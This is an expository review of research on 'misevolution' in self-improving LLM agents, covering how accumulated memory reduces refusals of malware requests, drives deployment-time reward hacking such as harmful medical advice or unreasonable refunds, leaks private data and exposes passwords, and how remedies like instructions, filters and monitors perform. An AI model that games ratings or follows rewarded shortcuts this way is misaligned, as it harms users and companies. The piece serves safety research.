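In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways, whether the agent changes its model weights, tools, workflow or memory. They report that memory can do damage in two ways: the agent refuses harmful requests less often, and it engages in "deployment-time reward hacking", repeating whatever earned high scores before, even when this harms the user or the company.

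### Fewer refusals after ordinary bug fixing

The first experiment used SE-Agent, a coding agent that distils strategies from its own attempts. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B and went through three rounds of learning on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Shao and colleagues then put the resulting memory into the prompt and tested the model on RedCode-Gen, which contains 160 requests for malware such as spyware and ransomware.

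The model refused 159 of 160 requests (99.4%) without memory and 87 (54.4%) with it. Successful attacks rose from 1 to 33. The other 40 responses with memory received scores between refusal and success, which the judge model gives to irrelevant or incomplete code.

This result is striking because the memory came from ordinary bug fixing, but the prompt changed in other ways too. When memory was included, the original one-line description of the model as a helpful coding assistant was followed by a suggestion to use lessons from "previous successful software engineering tasks" to complete the current one. This suggestion was repeated above each block of memory. That wording encourages the model to finish the task, and it might have reduced refusals even with nothing useful in the memory.

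The prompt was also longer, and length alone can affect refusals. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded harmful requests with up to 200,000 tokens of random or coherent text. With random padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%, while GPT-5's stayed high. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the abstract, but only to half its original level according to the main text. At that length Grok 4 Fast also failed the harmless tasks, so the padding had impaired much more than its refusals.

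Length can therefore raise or lower refusal rates, depending on the model, and Qwen3-Coder wasn't among the models tested for this. The comparison on RedCode-Gen has only two conditions, accumulated memory and no memory, so it can't separate the possible causes. Researchers would also need to test the model with a neutral text of the same length as the memory, under the same instructions.

### Histories that reward the wrong action

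In the second experiment, Shao and colleagues tested reward hacking with histories they wrote by hand for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent read three successful and three failed past interactions, along with the success rate of each available action, and then answered a new request. In one medical case, the history favoured reassurance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro advised a user who had been shot to breathe deeply.

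Leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the harmful action that had succeeded in the past in more than 60% of cases. Of the seven models tested, GPT-5 had the lowest rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. Without memory, the rate was zero for every model.

The zero for the agent without memory is less informative than it looks, because under the printed instructions the judge model was to assess whether the agent's memory led it to an inappropriate decision, and an agent without memory can hardly meet that description. The prompt also steered the agent toward the high-scoring action. The customer-service version named the agent "CS-Optimizer-9000" and defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. The experiment is good evidence that models follow a misleading record when the prompt presents it as a guide to success, but it doesn't show that an agent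 would build up such a record by itself.

In a further experiment, Shao and colleagues let an agent's history grow as it served simulated customers for 100 rounds. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-72B, and they tested it on ten fixed requests every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and afterwards it treated refunds as the way to earn high ratings. They conclude that a single incident can trigger such a collapse.

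That is plausible, since an agent that retrieves only a few episodes can be strongly influenced by one of them. But this is one run, each test request accounts for ten percentage points, and a decline spread over nine rounds would look just as sudden. It is also unclear what the simulated customers rewarded. The paper includes instructions for a rater who gives a high score only if a salesperson lies about a drone. These instructions may belong to a different scenario, but if the refund runs used something similar, the ratings favoured bad behaviour by design.

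### Will shortcuts take over the memory?

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TAME*, give memory misevolution a formal definition. Let *r*_task measure success on ordinary tasks and *r*_trust measure trustworthy behaviour, and let E stand for the average. Memory misevolution occurs when

d/d*t* E[*r*_task] ≥ 0 while d/d*t* E[*r*_trust] < 0

The agent's task performance holds steady or improves while its trustworthiness declines. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to success-only storage, which sets a minimum for usefulness but not for trustworthiness. If some shortcuts score well but are unsafe or unreliable, the agent will store them, retrieve them and store them again. In the extreme case, they write, the share of untrustworthy strategies in memory approaches 100%.

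Success-only storage leads to that limit only if shortcuts pass the success test more often than careful strategies do and the agent chooses its strategy mainly based on what it finds in memory. The shortcuts must also stay in memory, and the backbone model must not keep supplying careful solutions of its own.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the last condition matters. Suppose shortcuts succeed in 90% of tasks and careful strategies in 60%. If the agent always follows a randomly chosen record, shortcuts gradually take over the store. Now suppose the agent ignores its memory and works carefully in 20% of tasks. If *x* is the share of shortcuts in the store, each task adds on average 0.8 × 0.9*x* shortcut records and 0.6(1 − 0.8*x*) careful ones, so the share settles at 50%. If careful strategies succeed in 75% of tasks, the share of shortcuts falls toward zero, even though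 shortcuts still succeed more often.

The argument also assumes that a bad strategy carries over to other tasks, so that a shortcut learned on mathematics problems makes the agent's answers about privacy or fairness worse. Whether this happens is an empirical question.

### Trust scores before and after learning

Cheng and colleagues built a benchmark called Trust-Memevo to measure the effect. An agent starts with an empty memory and works through ordinary tasks in science, mathematics, tool use or programming. After each task, it learns only whether its answer was correct. The researchers then freeze the memory and give the agent between 298 and 946 test items, depending on the field. The items cover safety, robustness, truthfulness, privacy and fairness, though not all five in every field.

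The table shows the percentage of trustworthy responses with an empty memory and after the last stage of learning. The Memento method stores past episodes and reflections on them. TAME is the remedy Cheng and colleagues propose.

| Backbone and field | Dynamic Cheatsheet | Memento | ReasoningBank | TAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, science | 75.3 → 81.5 | 79.0 → 77.4 | 80.2 → 79.9 | 82.3 → 81.6 |
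| Qwen3-32B, mathematics | 60.9 → 55.3 | 59.7 → 55.7 | 55.0 → 50.7 | 58.2 → 56.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, tool use | 69.8 → 67.8 | 70.1 → 69.1 | 77.5 → 76.2 | 81.2 → 79.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, programming | 39.7 → 39.0 | 40.3 → 39.7 | 46.2 → 39.5 | 52.2 → 52.2 |
| GPT-5.2, science | 71.4 → 78.2 | 75.3 → 79.5 | 81.3 → 79.8 | 81.7 → 80.7 |
| GPT-5.2, mathematics | 68.3 → 66.7 | 68.4 → 66.9 | 69.0 → 67.3 | 70.4 → 71.1 |
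| GPT-5.2, tool use | 66.4 → 60.4 | 61.1 → 64.4 | 75.8 → 58.1 | 76.2 → 72.8 |
| GPT-5.2, programming | 78.7 → 80.0 | 79.2 → 80.5 | 84.6 → 84.4 | 85.7 → 84.7 |

With the three existing methods, trust scores fell in 18 of 24 cases, but the average change was a drop of only about 1.5 points. The largest fall, 17.7 points for ReasoningBank with GPT-5.2 on tool use, doesn't clearly fit the definition of misevolution, because the agent also did worse on the tasks than it did without memory (44.8% against 48.6%). ReasoningBank also learns from failures, so storing only successes can't be the whole explanation. These results support a modest and uneven drift, not a memory full of untrustworthy strategies.

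The starting scores show a larger effect. On the science items, GPT-5.2 scored 60.7% as a plain model and 81.3% inside ReasoningBank with an empty memory. The instructions that come with a memory method can evidently change scores by about 20 points, so the altered prompt in the malware experiment is a serious concern.

TAME attaches two things to each stored lesson, a usefulness score *Q* and a written warning about possible risks. *Q* starts at 0.5. After each task that used the lesson, an evaluator model estimates how much the lesson contributed to the result (*c*, between 0 and 1), and the system updates the score:

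new *Q* = *Q* + 0.2*c*(*r* − *Q*)

Here *r* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A lesson's *Q* rises from 0.5 to 0.6 if the lesson contributed fully to a success, and falls to 0.4 if it contributed fully to a failure. Among lessons from similar tasks, the agent retrieves those with the highest *Q* and reads their warnings along with them.

After learning, TAME had a higher trust score than the three existing methods in all eight settings, partly because it usually started higher. Its score still fell in six of them, and the average change across all eight was a drop of 1.1 points. The warnings seem to matter little. On the science tasks, removing them lowered the trust score from 80.9% to 80.2% after the first stage and made no difference after the second. One reason may be that *Q* depends only on task success, so an unsafe shortcut that works still rises in the ranking.

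### Ordinary accumulation over time

Safety can appear to decline simply because the tasks change. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from one Enron employee's mailbox in the period before the company collapsed. Violations accumulated with and without memory as the emails became more sensitive. The researchers therefore saved a copy of the memory after every 200 interactions and tested each copy on the same 40 requests, without storing the answers.

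A violation counted as caused by memory only if the reply was unsafe with memory and safe without it, and the unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved. In one example, a medical assistant includes one patient's details in a reply to another patient. A longer prompt alone couldn't supply those details, so this test rules out the simplest length-based explanation.

In two synthetic offices, a medical practice and a university registrar, the rate generally rose as the memory grew. It reached 30% to 50% for designs that search widely through old material, and mostly stayed between 10% and 20% for one that keeps only recent interactions. On the Enron emails, rates were about 5% to 15%. Shuffling the interactions preserved most of the increase, so the increase depended more on what the memory contained than on the order of the interactions.

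These rates don't estimate everyday risk. The main set of requests came from ones that had already caused a violation in a pilot run, and the registrar's records deliberately included siblings and students with similar names. A human check found that only 81 of the 161 violations the judge model attributed to memory were real. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the judge's errors don't depend on memory size and so can't create the upward trend. That isn't certain, because the judge commonly counted it as a leak when the agent gave a person their own data, which can happen only once the data is in memory. The violations also came mainly from mixing up people or using outdated facts, not from copying successful shortcuts.

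Their second experiment is closer to a remembered success. An agent with access to a developer's computer follows a note it saved earlier on how to run a routine job, such as a health check, and may expose passwords in doing so. The researchers kept the note fixed and added up to 20,000 tokens of routine developer interactions to the memory. The agents exposed passwords more often in all seven combinations of model and platform, and none ever flagged the problem. With GPT-5.4, the exposure rate levelled off at 10% of the 20 jobs on one platform and reached 30% on the other.

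Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that the extra text draws attention away from safety instructions, and that frequent mentions of configurations make access to passwords seem normal. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. Adding the same amount of text about an unrelated topic, such as gardening, would show how much length contributes.

Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, tested how biased user ratings affect unsafe behaviour. They ran the same three rounds with and without a simulated user who praised risky shortcuts and criticised caution. Averaged over nine models and both kinds of task, the unsafe rates were 76%, 80% and 80% without these ratings, and 75%, 85% and 88% with them, so biased ratings had added about 8 points by the third round. (These averages are calculated from the paper's results for individual models. Its text gives different figures for two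 of them: 75.2% for the second round without ratings and 71.6% for the first round with them.) The memories contained planted misleading entries from the start, so the overall rates are weak evidence about ordinary accumulation.

The increase in the unsafe rate from round to round is a poor measure of the damage from memory, because later questions are sometimes harder. On tasks involving tools, Qwen3-32B's unsafe rate rose from 78.3% to 89.2% without memory, almost exactly as it did with memory.

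### How much caution the remedies restored

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, and to decide independently. In Shao and colleagues' malware test, this instruction restored 20 of the 72 lost refusals and reduced successful attacks from 33 to 21. Before the agent had any memory, there was 1 successful attack. In the hand-written cases, the instruction lowered the average unsafe rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

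Biased ratings weaken such instructions. On questions without tools, Xie and colleagues' safety instruction reduced the average unsafe rate from 76.2% to 55.5% in the first round, but by the third round of biased ratings the rate had risen to 69.6%. When the model had web search and a tool to correct its memory, the rate was 49.9% instead. Some of that benefit may come from the search. On tasks that involve tools, where the model could correct its memory but not search the web, the corresponding rate was still 81.9%.

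An external safety filter can raise an agent's trust score without stopping it from falling as the agent learns. In the Trust-Memevo tests, adding a filter to ReasoningBank with Qwen3-32B raised the initial trust score on programming from 46.2% to 87.5%, but the score still fell to 76.9%. The filter also reduced accuracy on one set of science questions from 87.5% to 75.0%.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues propose having a monitor check the retrieved material before the agent replies. If the monitor predicts a violation, the agent can drop the suspicious items or answer without memory, which should restore its original behaviour for that request. The monitor caught 97% of violations in the medical office and 98% at the registrar, but judging by its other scores, roughly half of its warnings were false alarms. An agent that acted on every warning would often discard useful memories unnecessarily.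 The published results cover the monitor's predictions, but not how many violations remain when an agent acts on them.
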